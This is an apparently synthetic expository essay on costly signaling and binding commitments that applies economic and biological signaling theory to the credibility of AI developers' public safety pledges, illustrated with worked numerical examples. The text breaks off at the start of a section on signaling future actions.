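# Costly signaling and binding commitment in corporate safety pledges

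## Safety pledges, costs and credibility: the basic ideas

A corporate safety pledge is a company's public promise to limit its own conduct for the sake of safety, for example by testing a product before release or halting work that has become too dangerous. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make such pledges about their most capable models. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, promised in 2023 to pause under certain conditions. Other people must decide how far to rely on these promises. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly among job seekers and rival states, and they distinguish two ways to make a promise believable. A company can give up something that a less careful company would not, or it can arrange to lose something later if it breaks its word.

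Suppose an AI developer spends heavily on safety this year, hiring researchers, paying for outside testing and building a test facility. It also promises to stop if its models become too dangerous. What can a government or a customer learn about the promise from the spending?

Money a developer has already spent on safety gives it no financial reason to keep a promise to stop development, because the money is gone whether it stops or carries on. By the time the promise comes due, a rival may be close behind, and stopping may cost far more than the safety work did. The earlier spending may still be evidence of what the developer cares about, but a developer with no interest in safety might spend the same amount to gain trust.

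### Two problems for the outsider

"The outsider" here means whoever must decide whether to trust the firm, be it a government, a customer, a recruit or the public. The outsider faces a problem of missing information because it does not know the firm's type, meaning what the firm privately cares about, and in particular whether it would keep a safety pledge when doing so is expensive.

The other problem concerns what a firm of any type will do when it is tempted to break its pledge. Temptation here means what the firm would gain by breaking the pledge at the moment of choice, and it can be large enough that even a sincere firm gives in. This problem would remain even if the outsider knew what everyone in the company was thinking.

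*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) draws the same distinction in discussing how the United States could reassure rival states about its future use of powerful AI. It defines a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something later, and considers it credible if the other side believes the pledger will uphold it. A pledger can convey believable information about its intentions, or change its own future choices so that breaking the pledge is no longer in its interest or no longer possible. Patell and Guest note that information is enough only if the problem would disappear once the other side fully knew the pledger's motives and capabilities. If the pledger will have a real incentive to renege, that incentive has to change. The paper is about states, but the distinction doesn't depend on the pledger being one.

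Standard signaling models assume that a firm's type stays fixed. In real companies, the people in charge change, and so do the aims of those who stay. A type shift is a change like this that happens after the firm has sent its signal. It can make honest evidence about the firm this year a poor guide to how the firm will be next year.

### Signals and cheap talk

The simplest thing a firm can do is say that it is careful. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking it. Such talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a company, Rayco, that wants to put an able worker in a demanding job and a less able one in an undemanding job. Only the worker, Sally, knows her ability. If a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding job, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can just ask her. But if the demanding job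 pays better and Rayco has trouble monitoring performance, Sally wants that job whatever her ability, so she always claims high ability and Rayco learns nothing.

A developer that says it takes safety seriously is like the Sally who wants the better-paid job, because careful and careless firms both want outsiders to think they are careful. Farrell and Rabin observe that real people lie less than game theory predicts, so ordinary talk may carry more information than the model allows, but an outsider with much at stake would be unwise to rely on that.

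A signal is any observable action from which outsiders infer a firm's type, and useful signals are costly. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) founded the formal study of signaling, using education as its example. Schooling can identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing an employer needs. *Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) uses the example of a second-hand car whose owner knows whether it is good or bad, while the buyer does not. Every owner will praise the car, but an owner can also offer to pay for all repairs for up to four months, which is cheap if the car is good and expensive if it is bad.

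Several kinds of equilibrium are then possible. An equilibrium is a stable outcome in which nobody would do better by changing only their own behavior. In a separating equilibrium, different types act differently, so the action reveals the type. For example, only owners of good cars offer the warranty, so the buyer can tell them from owners of bad cars. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike, so the buyer learns nothing from the action. Kreps and Sobel also describe mixtures, in which some types pool while others separate, or one type imitates another only some of the time.

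### Four kinds of cost

A worker has paid for a diploma whatever happens next, while a seller who offers a car warranty pays only if the car breaks down. Spence (1976), in *Informational Aspects of Market Structure*, distinguished signals whose cost does not depend on how the buyer responds from contracts whose terms depend on what the buyer later observes. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied the idea to states in a crisis. A leader can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, or tie hands by creating audience costs, which are the loss of standing or support that follows from publicly going back on one's word.

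Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two devices differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on later conduct. The sender bears a sunk cost now, whatever it does later, and a tied-hands cost later, only if it fails to follow through. Combining these two properties gives four types of cost, and Quek named the other two installment costs and reducible costs. The corporate examples in this table are illustrations.

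| | The firm bears the cost whatever it does later | The cost depends on whether the firm keeps its pledge |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm pays now** | **Sunk cost:** it pays outside experts to test this year's model | **Reducible cost:** it places a deposit with a third party, who returns the money if the firm keeps the pledge |
| **The firm pays later** | **Installment cost:** it signs a five-year contract with safety auditors that it cannot cancel | **Tied hands:** it promises in public to pause, and will lose customers and staff if it does not |

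The columns matter more than the rows for the problem of temptation. Suppose breaking the pledge would gain the firm 50. If the firm has already spent 40 on testing, or owes 40 in auditors' fees in any case, it is 40 poorer whether it keeps the pledge or breaks it, so breaking still gains it 50. If it would instead lose 40 by breaking the pledge, the gain shrinks to 10. Costs in the left-hand column can therefore work only by revealing the firm's type, while those in the right-hand column can also change what the firm will want to do.

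A deposit of 40 and a penalty of 40 have the same effect on that final choice, but the deposit is more dependable because the firm has already paid it. A reputational penalty depends on customers, staff or voters caring enough to impose it, and Patell and Guest count independence from such audiences as an advantage of reducible costs. They also concede that placing assets in escrow to guarantee restraint is largely untried. Quek's own examples concern threats, where a state recovers its outlay by fighting. Bomb shelters, for instance, cost money now but reduce losses in a later war. For a safety pledge, the firm must instead get its money back by showing restraint.

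Real signals usually mix several kinds of cost. Quek points out that when the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Similarly, for a developer's test facility, the building is a sunk cost and the staff's yearly wages are an installment cost. Some installment costs are irrevocable, but others last only as long as the sender keeps paying. A firm that announces a five-year safety budget can cut it in the second year, so the announcement is itself a promise that needs something to make it credible. Quek observes that installment costs of this sort create a commitment problem, which may require tied hands to solve.

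Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied the fourfold scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a policy paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They class investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost, tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers as an installment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product, and they class the revenue it lost as an installment cost. That label fits at the time of the decision, when the losses are still to come, but a year later the same losses are sunk costs.

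Their general definition of costly signals doesn't fully match the scheme. It covers statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down, which leaves out sunk costs, because the sender pays those either way. This obscures the distinction that the developer's safety budget raises. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* sensibly cautions that companies may think about these costs differently from governments and that not every signal is intentional.

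Theorists are still working out how the devices compare. In a model in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), creating audience costs works better than burning money if sufficiently large audience costs are feasible, and worse if they are not.

### A careful and a careless developer

Suppose there are two possible developers, one careful and one careless, that look alike from outside. Each promises to stop if its models become too dangerous. An outsider sees what the developer says and does, then decides whether to trust it. Unless stated otherwise, being trusted is worth 100 to either developer, in contracts, recruits and lighter regulation. Later, the developer either keeps its pledge or breaks it.

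In the easiest version, the careful developer always keeps its pledge and the careless one never does, so the outsider only needs to find out which one it is facing. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, studies a harder version about states that join treaties and alliances. Reliable states differ from unreliable ones only in that they gain more from cooperation, and without a penalty even the reliable ones renege.

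In the example, suppose the temptation to break the pledge is 30 for the careful developer and 70 for the careless one. A developer that wins trust and then breaks its pledge gets the full 100. If it keeps the pledge, it gets 70 if it is careful and 30 if it is careless. Without a penalty, both will break the pledge, so the outsider should trust neither.

A penalty of 50 for breaking the pledge would reduce the value of breaking it to 50. The careful developer would then keep its word, since 70 is more than 50, but the careless one would break it, since 50 is more than 30. A penalty of 80 would make both keep their word. Martin thinks real institutions seldom reach that level and calls them weak commitment devices, citing a finding that members of military alliances break their commitments in wartime about 25 percent of the time.

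With the penalty at 50, the outsider again needs to know the developer's type, because only one of the two will keep its pledge. An upfront cost can reveal the type. Suppose a developer must spend 60 on safety before anyone will consider trusting it. The careful developer pays because it still comes out 10 ahead, while the careless one would lose 10 and doesn't pay, so the outsider can tell them apart. Any amount between 50 and 70 works, but above 70 neither developer pays. Below 50, both find it worthwhile to pay if the outsider will then trust them, so the outsider must rely on the prior odds. In that case, if a kept pledge benefits the outsider as much as a broken one hurts, the outsider should trust a paying developer only if the careful type was more likely from the start.

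In this model, the upfront cost distinguishes the careful developer only because there is a penalty for breaking the pledge. Without the penalty, each developer would gain 100 from being trusted and then break its pledge, so either would pay any upfront cost that the other would. Upfront spending can distinguish the careful firm without a penalty only if something else makes the spending cheaper, or the trust more valuable, for that firm.

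### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Models of this kind show what follows from given costs and temptations, but they cannot supply those figures for an actual company. The range of 50 to 70 follows from temptations and a penalty made up for the example. An outsider who does not know a real firm's temptation to within a factor of ten cannot work out the corresponding range for that firm.

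Experiments can test whether people reason as the models assume. Quek used experiments because actual signals combine several costs in a noisy setting, whereas an experimenter can describe a dispute between "Country X" and "Country Z" and vary one cost at a time. However, the experiments are artificial, and members of the public judging an imaginary threat are in a different position from a regulator judging a developer.

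Market data come from real firms with money at stake, but firms choose which pledges to make. Research on treaties shows how much this choice can matter. Martin describes a study by Jana von Stein of an International Monetary Fund rule that bars certain currency restrictions. Von Stein found that the states that accepted the rule were largely those that could easily comply, and that accepting it constrained them very little. Companies that make a pledge may likewise be those that could easily keep it, so comparing them with other companies could overstate the pledge's effect.

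Charters and other founding documents establish who can appoint and dismiss a company's leaders, and therefore whose disposition an outsider needs to judge. Case records are the most direct evidence of whether a company will keep a pledge, because they cover what it did when keeping its word became expensive. But there are few of them, and the company's behavior in each case has several possible explanations. Legal texts specify what a company would owe for a breach and who may enforce the pledge. They don't show whether anyone would go to court, or whether the sum would matter to a company with billions in revenue.

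## Theory: costs that reveal what kind of firm is paying

The job-market model that Spence published in 1973 shows how upfront spending can reveal a type that finds the spending cheaper.

### Spence's job market

The employer in Spence's model cannot tell how productive an applicant will be and may not find out until long after hiring. It can observe indices, which the applicant cannot change, such as age or a past record, and signals, which the applicant chooses, such as education.

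Some applicants will produce 1 for the employer and others 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, counting effort and time as well as money. Suppose the employer believes that applicants with at least 1.5 units will produce 2 and the rest will produce 1, and sets wages equal to those amounts. Any other amount of education above zero adds cost without raising the wage, so each applicant chooses between 1.5 units and none. Getting 1.5 units raises the wage by 1. It would cost less productive applicants 1.5, so they get no education, but it costs more productive applicants only 0.75, so they enroll.

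The employer later sees its recruits perform as it expected, so it keeps offering the same wages, and the next applicants make the same choices. Spence calls the employer's beliefs self-confirming.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups, so there are infinitely many separating equilibria. The employer learns the same thing in each, but a higher requirement costs productive applicants more. With a requirement of 1.5, productive applicants end up with 1.25 and the others with 1. If the two groups are equally large, an employer that ignored education would pay everyone the average of 1.5, and both groups would be better off.

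Pooling equilibria exist too. If the employer expects education to reveal nothing, nobody acquires any. If the employer assumes that people without a small amount of education are unproductive, everyone may acquire that amount, and the requirement can last indefinitely without conveying any information.

Theorists have since tried to narrow the possibilities. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the Nobel prize that Spence shared, describes a proof by John Riley that only the lowest separating level remains possible if employers experiment with wages. Many later refinements of equilibrium select the same level.

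### The condition that makes it work

The same reasoning applies to the two developers. In the simplest version of the example, only the careful developer keeps its pledge, and trust is again worth 100 to each. Suppose a unit of safety work costs the careful developer 1 and the careless one 2. Outsiders trust any developer that has done a required number of units.

| Units required | Careful developer's gain from complying | Careless developer's gain from complying | Who complies |
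|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 20 | Both |
| 60 | 40 | −20 | Only the careful one |
| 90 | 10 | −80 | Only the careful one |
| 110 | −10 | −120 | Neither |

Any level from 50 to 100 separates the careful developer from the careless one, assuming that the careless developer doesn't choose 50, where it would just break even, and that the careful one is still willing to choose 100, where it would just break even. The cheapest separating level is 50, and outsiders learn no more at 90. More generally, if trust is worth V and each unit costs the careful developer a and the careless one b, the separating levels run from V/b to V/a.

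A smaller cost difference makes separation more expensive for the careful developer. If the careless developer paid 1.1 per unit instead of 2, the range would start at about 91, and the careful developer would have to give up at least 91 of the 100 it gained from trust. If both paid 1, both would comply with any requirement below 100 and neither with any above it, so no requirement could separate them. Spence makes the same point about education, which can never be an informative signal if it costs everyone the same. With equal costs, only unequal gains from trust could separate the two developers.

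Each additional unit of the signal must cost the worse type more than it costs the better type. A careless developer with expensive offices has higher total costs, but it pays for the offices whether or not it does safety work, so that expense doesn't deter it from imitating a careful developer.

Being able to signal benefits a careful developer only if outsiders would otherwise have trusted neither developer. If they would have trusted both anyway, the careful developer gives up 50 for trust it would have had without signaling. Similarly, in Spence's numerical example, productive workers can end up better off only if they are a minority.

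Spence's model fits AI developers imperfectly. The employer in the model keeps hiring, so experience eventually corrects any mistaken belief about the education levels it actually sees. Outsiders deal with a handful of developers and seldom see one face a serious temptation, so they could misread safety spending for years. Spence also limits the model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling. Large developers make public claims all the time, so they may also have a reputation to protect.

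### The handicap principle and its critics

Biologists have a similar idea. A peacock's tail seems to make survival harder, and in 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that this is its purpose. A male that survives despite his tail has passed a test, so a female can be confident of his quality. This idea, known as the handicap principle, is still the most popular explanation of honest animal signals. If it also held for companies, outsiders could judge a safety signal by how much it hurt the company that sent it.

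Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that the idea is wrong and that biologists accepted it through a misunderstanding. Early critics objected that a choosy female's sons would inherit the burden along with the quality, and several mathematical models of Zahavi's argument failed. In 1977 Zahavi suggested instead that the same display burdens a weak male more than a strong one, and males adjust their displays accordingly. Alan Grafen built a model of this kind in 1990 and concluded that it vindicated the handicap principle.

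Penn and Számadó reply that Grafen vindicated only the second idea, and that his model is virtually identical to Spence's. In his model, the signal stays honest because exaggerating would be too costly for weak males, not because of the cost that strong males bear.

A general proof followed from Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. In the simpler of their two cases, a sender's payoff is B(z) + T(z). Here z is the amount of some resource that the sender obtains by signaling, B is the benefit of having it, and T is whatever else the sender gains or loses by sending the signal that obtains it. Let z* be the amount that the receiver would want to give if it knew the truth. Honesty is stable if the sender's payoff peaks at z*, which requires two things:

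- T′(z*) = −B′(z*), so that asking for slightly more costs as much as it brings in;
- T″(z*) < −B″(z*), so that the payoff falls on either side of z*.

Both conditions restrict how T changes around z*, but not T(z*) itself, which is what an honest sender gains or loses by signaling. An honest signal can therefore be costly, free or profitable, whether costs and benefits add or multiply. Grafen's honest signals were costly because he also assumed that the cost always rises with signal strength and that the weakest males send no signal and incur no cost.

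Számadó, Samu and Takács tested the point on 196 students in Budapest (*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, 2022). A computer assigned each sender high or low quality. The sender then chose one of two meaningless symbols, and a receiver who saw only the symbol decided whether to give the sender a resource worth 1,200 forints. The receiver also earned 1,200 forints for giving the resource to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one.

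Senders signaled honestly 49 percent of the time when the two symbols cost the same, about what chance would produce. When one symbol cost everyone 1,500 forints more than the other, the figure was 56 percent. It rose to 71 percent when that symbol cost low-quality senders an extra 1,500 and high-quality senders only an extra 200. The price high-quality senders paid for it made no significant difference, but this price ranged only from a charge of 100 forints to a reward of 100. That range is small compared with the prize, so the experiment could have missed the effect of a larger price. Receivers chose correctly only 58 percent of the time, even under the most favorable costs.

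Fully honest signaling may be uncommon even where it is possible. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, ran computer simulations in which both handicap signaling and partly honest signaling could evolve, and partly honest signaling was far more likely to evolve. For developers, partial honesty might mean that every careful developer pays for safety work and half of the careless ones do too. If the two types were equally common, two out of three paying developers would be careful. The spending would be some evidence that a developer is careful, but an outsider with much at stake would want stronger evidence.

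### How to read a safety bill

A developer's safety budget shows how much it spent, but outsiders need to know how much a careless developer would have had to spend to produce the same visible result, and whether that is more than the careless developer would gain from being trusted.

Suppose one developer spends 90 on safety reports that any firm could produce for the same amount. A careless firm would also spend 90 to gain trust worth 100, so the reports don't show whether the developer is careful. Another developer spends 10 to open its test records to outsiders. A careless firm could do this too, but it would lose 150 in sales once customers saw its records. Opening the records is therefore much better evidence of care, though it costs the developer a ninth as much.

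Making safety work cheaper for everyone can weaken the signal. If outsiders require 60 units, the careless developer in the running example faces a cost of 120 and doesn't comply. If a government refunded 40 to every firm that met the requirement, this cost would fall to 80 and the careless developer would comply too. The subsidy might still be good policy because it would pay for more safety work, but outsiders could no longer tell the two developers apart by whether they comply.

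### When the best firms don't signal

Low spending on safety is not always a bad sign. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (1998) showed in *Too Cool for School?* that the best types may decline to signal ("countersignaling") when the receiver has another, imperfect source of information.

In their example, a job applicant decides whether to mention good school grades. Applicants are equally likely to have low, medium or high productivity, worth 100, 600 and 900. Medium and high types have good grades and can mention them for free, while a low type would have to lie, at an expected cost of 600. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who always recommends high types, recommends medium types half the time, and never recommends low types.

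If the employer assumes that only medium types mention their grades, each type does best by behaving as the employer expects. A medium type gets 600 by mentioning its grades. If it kept quiet, it would have an even chance of passing for a high type or a low one, and would get 500 on average. A high type can count on the recommendation, so it gets 900 by keeping quiet and would get only 600 by mentioning its grades. A low type gets 100 by keeping quiet and would get nothing, after costs, by lying.

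Countersignaling works only if the outside information reliably separates high types from low ones and less reliably separates medium types from low ones. In the example, countersignaling remains possible even if a quarter of low types get good recommendations and a quarter of high types get bad ones. But other equilibria then become plausible too, including the ordinary one in which high types also signal. In a laboratory experiment by Feltovich and colleagues, high types learned to countersignal.

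By analogy, a developer with a long, well-documented record of caution might publish fewer safety assurances than one with a middling record. But a careless developer would also stay silent if assurances were expensive for it, so outsiders can read silence as confidence only if they have good independent information about the developer.

### Signals from AI developers

In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock applies signaling theory to AI companies. Rosenstock uses "beneficence signaling" for all the ways developers can express that their technology and methods are good for society, such as publishing ethical principles, agreeing to independent audits and reporting scores on fairness tests. Developers also send signals unintentionally, because outsiders can draw conclusions from anything a developer visibly does.

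Rosenstock argues that outsiders cannot detect intentions. The employees who draft a company's ethical principles may be sincere, and the principles may still be useless for predicting what the company will do. Outsiders should therefore look for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle's high leap in front of a predator is hard to fake because it requires agility, whereas harmless frogs can copy the bright colors of poisonous ones. Attaching a cost to an easily faked signal can help, provided that honest senders can bear it.

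Rosenstock treats a signal's cost and the difficulty of faking it as two views of the same thing. The proof by Számadó and colleagues suggests distinguishing them, because the cost of faking a signal is what protects it, and a dishonest firm may be able to afford an expensive signal as easily as an honest one.

A careless developer's cost of meeting a safety requirement can fall over time. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. If customers reward developers for high scores on a safety test, developers will look for ways to raise their scores without making their models safer. In the running example, a requirement of 60 units deters the careless developer while each unit costs it 2. Once shortcuts bring that cost below about 1.67, the developer will comply, and outsiders who still rely on the requirement will mistakenly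 trust the developer.

The paper is a conceptual one and gives no figures for what any of these signals would cost different developers.

### Would safety work cost a careless developer more?

These models assume, rather than show, that real safety work costs careless developers more. One can only ask where such a difference might come from.

Safety research may cost a careful developer less because it wants the results. Suppose a piece of research costs any developer 2 in salaries and delayed products, and the careful one values the findings at 1. Its net cost is 1, while a developer that doesn't care about the findings bears the full 2. This difference follows almost directly from what it means to be careful, but it applies only to genuine research. A careless developer that needs only the appearance of research could have a small team write similar-looking reports, and might pay less than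 the careful one.

Staffing could also cost a careful developer less than a careless one, because researchers who worry about safety may accept lower pay from a developer that shares their concern. However, job applicants have to judge a developer from the outside like everyone else, so a careless developer can hire them on the same terms, at least until they see how it operates and leave.

Outside inspection gives a stronger reason to expect a safety pledge to be more expensive for a developer that has cut corners. Inspectors have more faults to find, so the developer can expect to lose more through repairs, delays and lost sales, much as the owner of a bad car loses more by offering a warranty. But inspection mainly reveals the quality of a developer's current work. Spence observed that the cost of a signal may vary with one ability and not with another. A developer could easily be competent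 at testing models this year but unwilling to stop when stopping is expensive.

Some safety work also pays for itself. Customers want models that follow instructions reliably, so a developer may research reliability for purely commercial reasons. Spence warned that if education raised productivity enough relative to its cost, everyone would get a lot of education, and it might stop working as a signal. If each unit of safety work earned either developer 1.2 in extra sales, the careless developer's net cost would fall from 2 to 0.8, and outsiders would have to require 125 units instead of 50. If each unit earned 2 or more, no requirement would deter the careless developer.

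A suitable level of the signal may also be unavailable. In Spence's example, education comes only in blocks that are too small to deter one group or too large for the other. A developer might similarly have to choose between a routine audit equivalent to 30 units, which both types would accept, and a year's delay equivalent to 120, which neither would.

Differences in wealth could even reverse the signal. Suppose a rich but careless developer has spare chips and staff and pays 1 per unit of safety work, while a careful start-up pays 1.5. If outsiders' trust is worth 100 to each firm, the start-up will do at most 66 units and the rich developer will do almost 100. If outsiders require 80 units before they trust a firm, only the careless developer will comply.

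## Theory: burning money and advertising, applied to safety spending

In Spence's model, each unit of the signal costs the worse type more. Spending that costs every firm the same can also reveal a firm's type if trust is worth more to the better firm. Economists call such spending "money burning" when it is visible and has no direct use, so outsiders learn only from the fact that the firm spent the money. They developed the idea to explain advertising.

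### Advertising that tells buyers nothing

Many commercials contain almost no information about the product. *A Game Theory Model of Celebrity Endorsements* (Hertzendorf, 1996) mentions a one-minute commercial that Wilson Sporting Goods made for the 1995 Super Bowl. It cost $1 million to make and $2 million to air, and the company had no plans to televise it again.

In 1974 the economist Phillip Nelson proposed that spending on advertising could itself inform buyers about experience goods, whose quality they learn only by using them. Advertising can attract first-time buyers to a good or a bad product, but more of them come back for the good one. Its seller can therefore recoup advertising costs that the seller of a bad product cannot. A buyer who sees an expensive campaign can infer that the seller expects repeat business.

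The two developers can differ in the same way. Suppose outsiders trust any developer that has burned a required amount. The careful developer keeps their trust for years, which is worth 100 to it. Outsiders soon discover that the other developer is careless, so their trust is worth only 60 to it. The last column of the table shows the case where the careless developer can exploit trust before losing it.

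| Amount required | Careful developer (trust worth 100) | Careless developer that outsiders soon find out (trust worth 60) | Careless developer that can exploit trust (trust worth 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| 80 | Pays | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| 120 | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| 160 | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |

If trust is worth 100 to a careful developer and 60 to a careless one, any required spending between 60 and 100 separates them, because only the careful developer will pay it. But a careless developer might use light regulation to release models that a careful one would hold back, and trust could then be worth 150 to it. Deterring it would take at least 150, which is more than the careful developer will pay, so no amount can identify the careful developer. If outsiders required 120, only the careless developer would pay. Outsiders who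 understood this would not trust a firm for paying 120, and then neither developer would pay it.

Product markets have the same difficulty. In a 1978 model by Richard Schmalensee, bad products can be advertised more heavily than good ones because they are cheaper to make and so earn their sellers more per sale. Buyers respond to the advertising even when it indicates low quality. *Dissipative Advertising Signals Quality even without Repeat Purchases* (Linnemer, 2008) describes the model as a challenge to Nelson based on buyers' limited rationality.

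In 1984 Kihlstrom and Riordan identified two sets of conditions under which advertising could signal quality. If good sellers eventually become known even without advertising, it can signal quality only where quality requires specialized investments that raise a firm's fixed costs but not the cost of each additional unit. If sellers that don't advertise never become known, advertising might signal quality even when the bad product is somewhat cheaper to make.

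A developer pays for a safety research project once, but it pays for monitoring every time a customer uses the model. A careless developer that skimps on monitoring earns more from each customer who trusts it, so it has more reason to burn money to win that trust. This makes burned money a less informative signal of safety.

### When price does the work

Sellers can also signal quality through their prices. In a 1986 model by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, a seller of a new product chooses both a price and an amount to burn on advertising. *Does Competition Increase Advertising?* (Lai and Ng, 2023) restates the model with explicit formulas that allow a worked example.

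Suppose 1,000 potential buyers value a satisfactory product at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100. A good product costs $10 to make and satisfies all its buyers. A bad one costs nothing to make and satisfies half its buyers. Satisfied buyers can make one more purchase later, and the seller values a dollar of later profit at 90 cents now.

If buyers could see quality, the good seller would charge $55. Since they cannot, it charges about $71 and burns about $6,000 on advertising. A bad seller that charged $71 and passed for a good one would make about $29,800 before paying for advertising, compared with about $23,800 if buyers knew its product was bad. Having to burn the difference of about $6,000 removes its reason to imitate the good seller.

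The good seller uses both signals because a higher price has two effects. It reduces first-time sales, which hurts the bad seller more because it earns more on each sale. It also reduces repeat sales, which hurts the good seller more because more of its customers would have returned. Up to $71, raising the price costs an imitator more than it costs the good seller. Above $71, it costs the good seller more, so the good seller burns money instead of raising the price further.

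Without repeat sales, only the effect on first-time sales remains, and price alone signals quality, with no burned money. *High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality* (1991) makes this argument for high prices and predicts that they will fall as more buyers learn the product's quality. In the Milgrom and Roberts model, a low price can also signal quality without burned money if the high-quality product costs less to make.

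Delaying a launch resembles charging a high price, because the developer gives up sales. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one would each gain 100 from being trusted. Each month of delay costs the careful developer 20 in lost profit and the careless one 30, because the careless one spends less on monitoring and so would have earned more. A four-month delay costs them 80 and 120, so only the careful developer will accept it. The delay signals care because it costs the careless developer more, as in Spence's model, not because it burns money.

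The revenue Anthropic gave up by holding back Claude is hard to interpret without knowing how much the same delay would have cost a less careful company. A developer whose model isn't ready loses nothing by announcing that it will wait, and outsiders may not be able to tell that this is why it is waiting.

### Whether outsiders find out, and whether the firm is still there

In Nelson's argument, buyers discover quality by using the product. Credence goods never reveal their quality, even after use; Linnemer's examples are certain medical treatments and car repairs. A safety pledge is close to a credence good. Outsiders may learn about the quality of a developer's testing from accidents or leaks, but they learn whether the developer will stop under pressure only when the pressure comes. Until then, a careless developer enjoys the same trust as a careful one. If that made trust worth 95 to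 the careless developer instead of 60, the separating range would shrink to between 95 and 100.

Linnemer shows that burning money can still signal quality without repeat purchases if sellers differ in their costs as well as their quality. Buyers who see a high price then cannot tell whether it reflects high quality or high costs, so a high-quality seller needs a further signal.

Suppose a seller of the lowest quality, with costs of $4 per unit, does best by charging $10 and selling 100 units, for a profit of $600. A good seller with the same costs chooses the price at which it also sells 100 units, say $15. It makes $1,100 and burns $500 of it. A bad seller with costs of $2 per unit could copy this and keep $800, but it could make the same $800 by openly selling a bad product for $10. The two profits are equal whatever the imitator's costs are, so no bad seller gains by imitating.

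Burning money uses up everything the good seller gained from being good, leaving it with $600, the same as it would have made by selling the lowest quality. If trust in AI developers worked like this, outsiders could identify the careful ones, but no developer would have a financial reason to become careful.

The evidence is mixed even for ordinary products, whose quality buyers eventually learn. Linnemer reports that older studies only partly supported the idea that price and advertising signal quality. Three later studies, on American cars, compact disc players and prescription drugs, support it more strongly. The drug study found that firms were more likely to advertise newer and better drugs.

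A developer must also survive long enough to benefit from lasting trust. Suppose trust is worth 50 to either developer in the first year, and in later years adds another 50 for the careful developer but only 10 for the careless one. If both are sure to survive, the totals are 100 and 60, as before. If each has an even chance of closing after the first year, the totals fall to 75 and 55, and the range of spending that separates them is half as wide. If both are sure to close after the first year, trust is worth 50 to each, so burning money cannot distinguish them.

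Lai and Ng show that a greater risk of failure can raise or lower the amount a good seller burns. In the example with 1,000 buyers, suppose each seller has a one-in-three chance of closing before its customers return. Repeat sales then matter less, so the good seller relies more on price. It charges about $77 and burns about $3,300, down from $6,000. But if only the bad seller runs this risk, the good seller has much more repeat business to protect, so it charges only about $66. The lower price makes imitation more attractive, and the good seller has to burn about $9,200 to prevent it.

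Lai and Ng use this result to explain why studies disagree about whether competition increases advertising. By the same reasoning, a developer that cuts conspicuous safety spending when competition increases may be just as careful as before but less sure it will survive long enough to benefit from trust. A developer that spends more may be doing so only because weaker rivals have a stronger incentive to imitate it.

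### What outsiders can see, and what the money buys

Money burning works only if outsiders know how much the firm has burned. Hertzendorf studies a seller whose buyers see only some of its commercials. A bad seller can then buy fewer commercials than a good one would and hope that buyers don't notice. A celebrity endorsement makes this harder, because a viewer who sees Elton John in a single commercial can tell that the seller has spent millions. In Hertzendorf's model, a bad seller that advertises at all must pay as much for its endorsement as a good one, since a cheaper endorsement would reveal that it is bad.

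A publicized research budget is more like a long run of commercials of which outsiders see only a few. They may read the announcement and some of the resulting papers, but they cannot watch the money being spent, so a careless developer can spend less than it announced or count ordinary engineering as safety research. One large payment confirmed by a third party, such as a grant to a university with published accounts, would be better evidence for the same money. However, the spending that is easiest to confirm may not be what makes models safer. A developer that mainly wants trust might fund the grant and neglect less visible work that would do more good.

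Most safety budgets also buy something useful, so the developer burns less than it spends. To estimate how much it burns, outsiders need to subtract from the spending whatever a careless developer would get back, including extra sales, easier recruitment and good publicity.

Useless spending avoids this calculation but is wasteful. Useful spending can be both the better signal and the better policy if careful developers value the results and careless ones don't, because the results then reduce the net cost only for careful developers.

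### When a rival is signaling too

The sellers in these models have no competitors. In *Price Competition and Advertising Signals*, Hertzendorf and Overgaard (1999) consider two rivals, one selling a good product and the other a bad one. Each seller knows which it is, but buyers know only that there is one of each. If buyers cannot tell the products apart, competition drives both prices down to cost. Even the bad seller is better off when buyers can tell them apart, because it can charge more than cost to people who want a cheaper product.

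The good seller can identify itself by price alone when the difference in quality is large. When the difference is small, raising the price would send too many customers to the rival, so the good seller has to burn money. As the products become more alike, the amount it burns first rises, then falls toward zero because being known as slightly better is worth little.

A similar market for less careful products would make it cheaper for a careful developer to signal. Suppose a careless developer can earn 30 from customers who care only about price, but would lose them if it pretended to be careful. It would then gain 30 from pretending instead of 60, and the careful developer could deter it by burning 30. In the model, the firms that burn the most are moderately better than their rivals, so the size of a developer's safety budget is probably not a good measure of how far ahead it is on safety.

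In Hertzendorf and Overgaard's model, buyers know that one of the two sellers is good. Outsiders comparing two AI developers can't assume this. Both may be careless, so the one that spends more is not necessarily careful.

### Spending as a sign of plans

A firm might also burn money to show what it intends to do. *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992) studies this possibility in games where both players know each other's payoffs, so neither has a hidden type.

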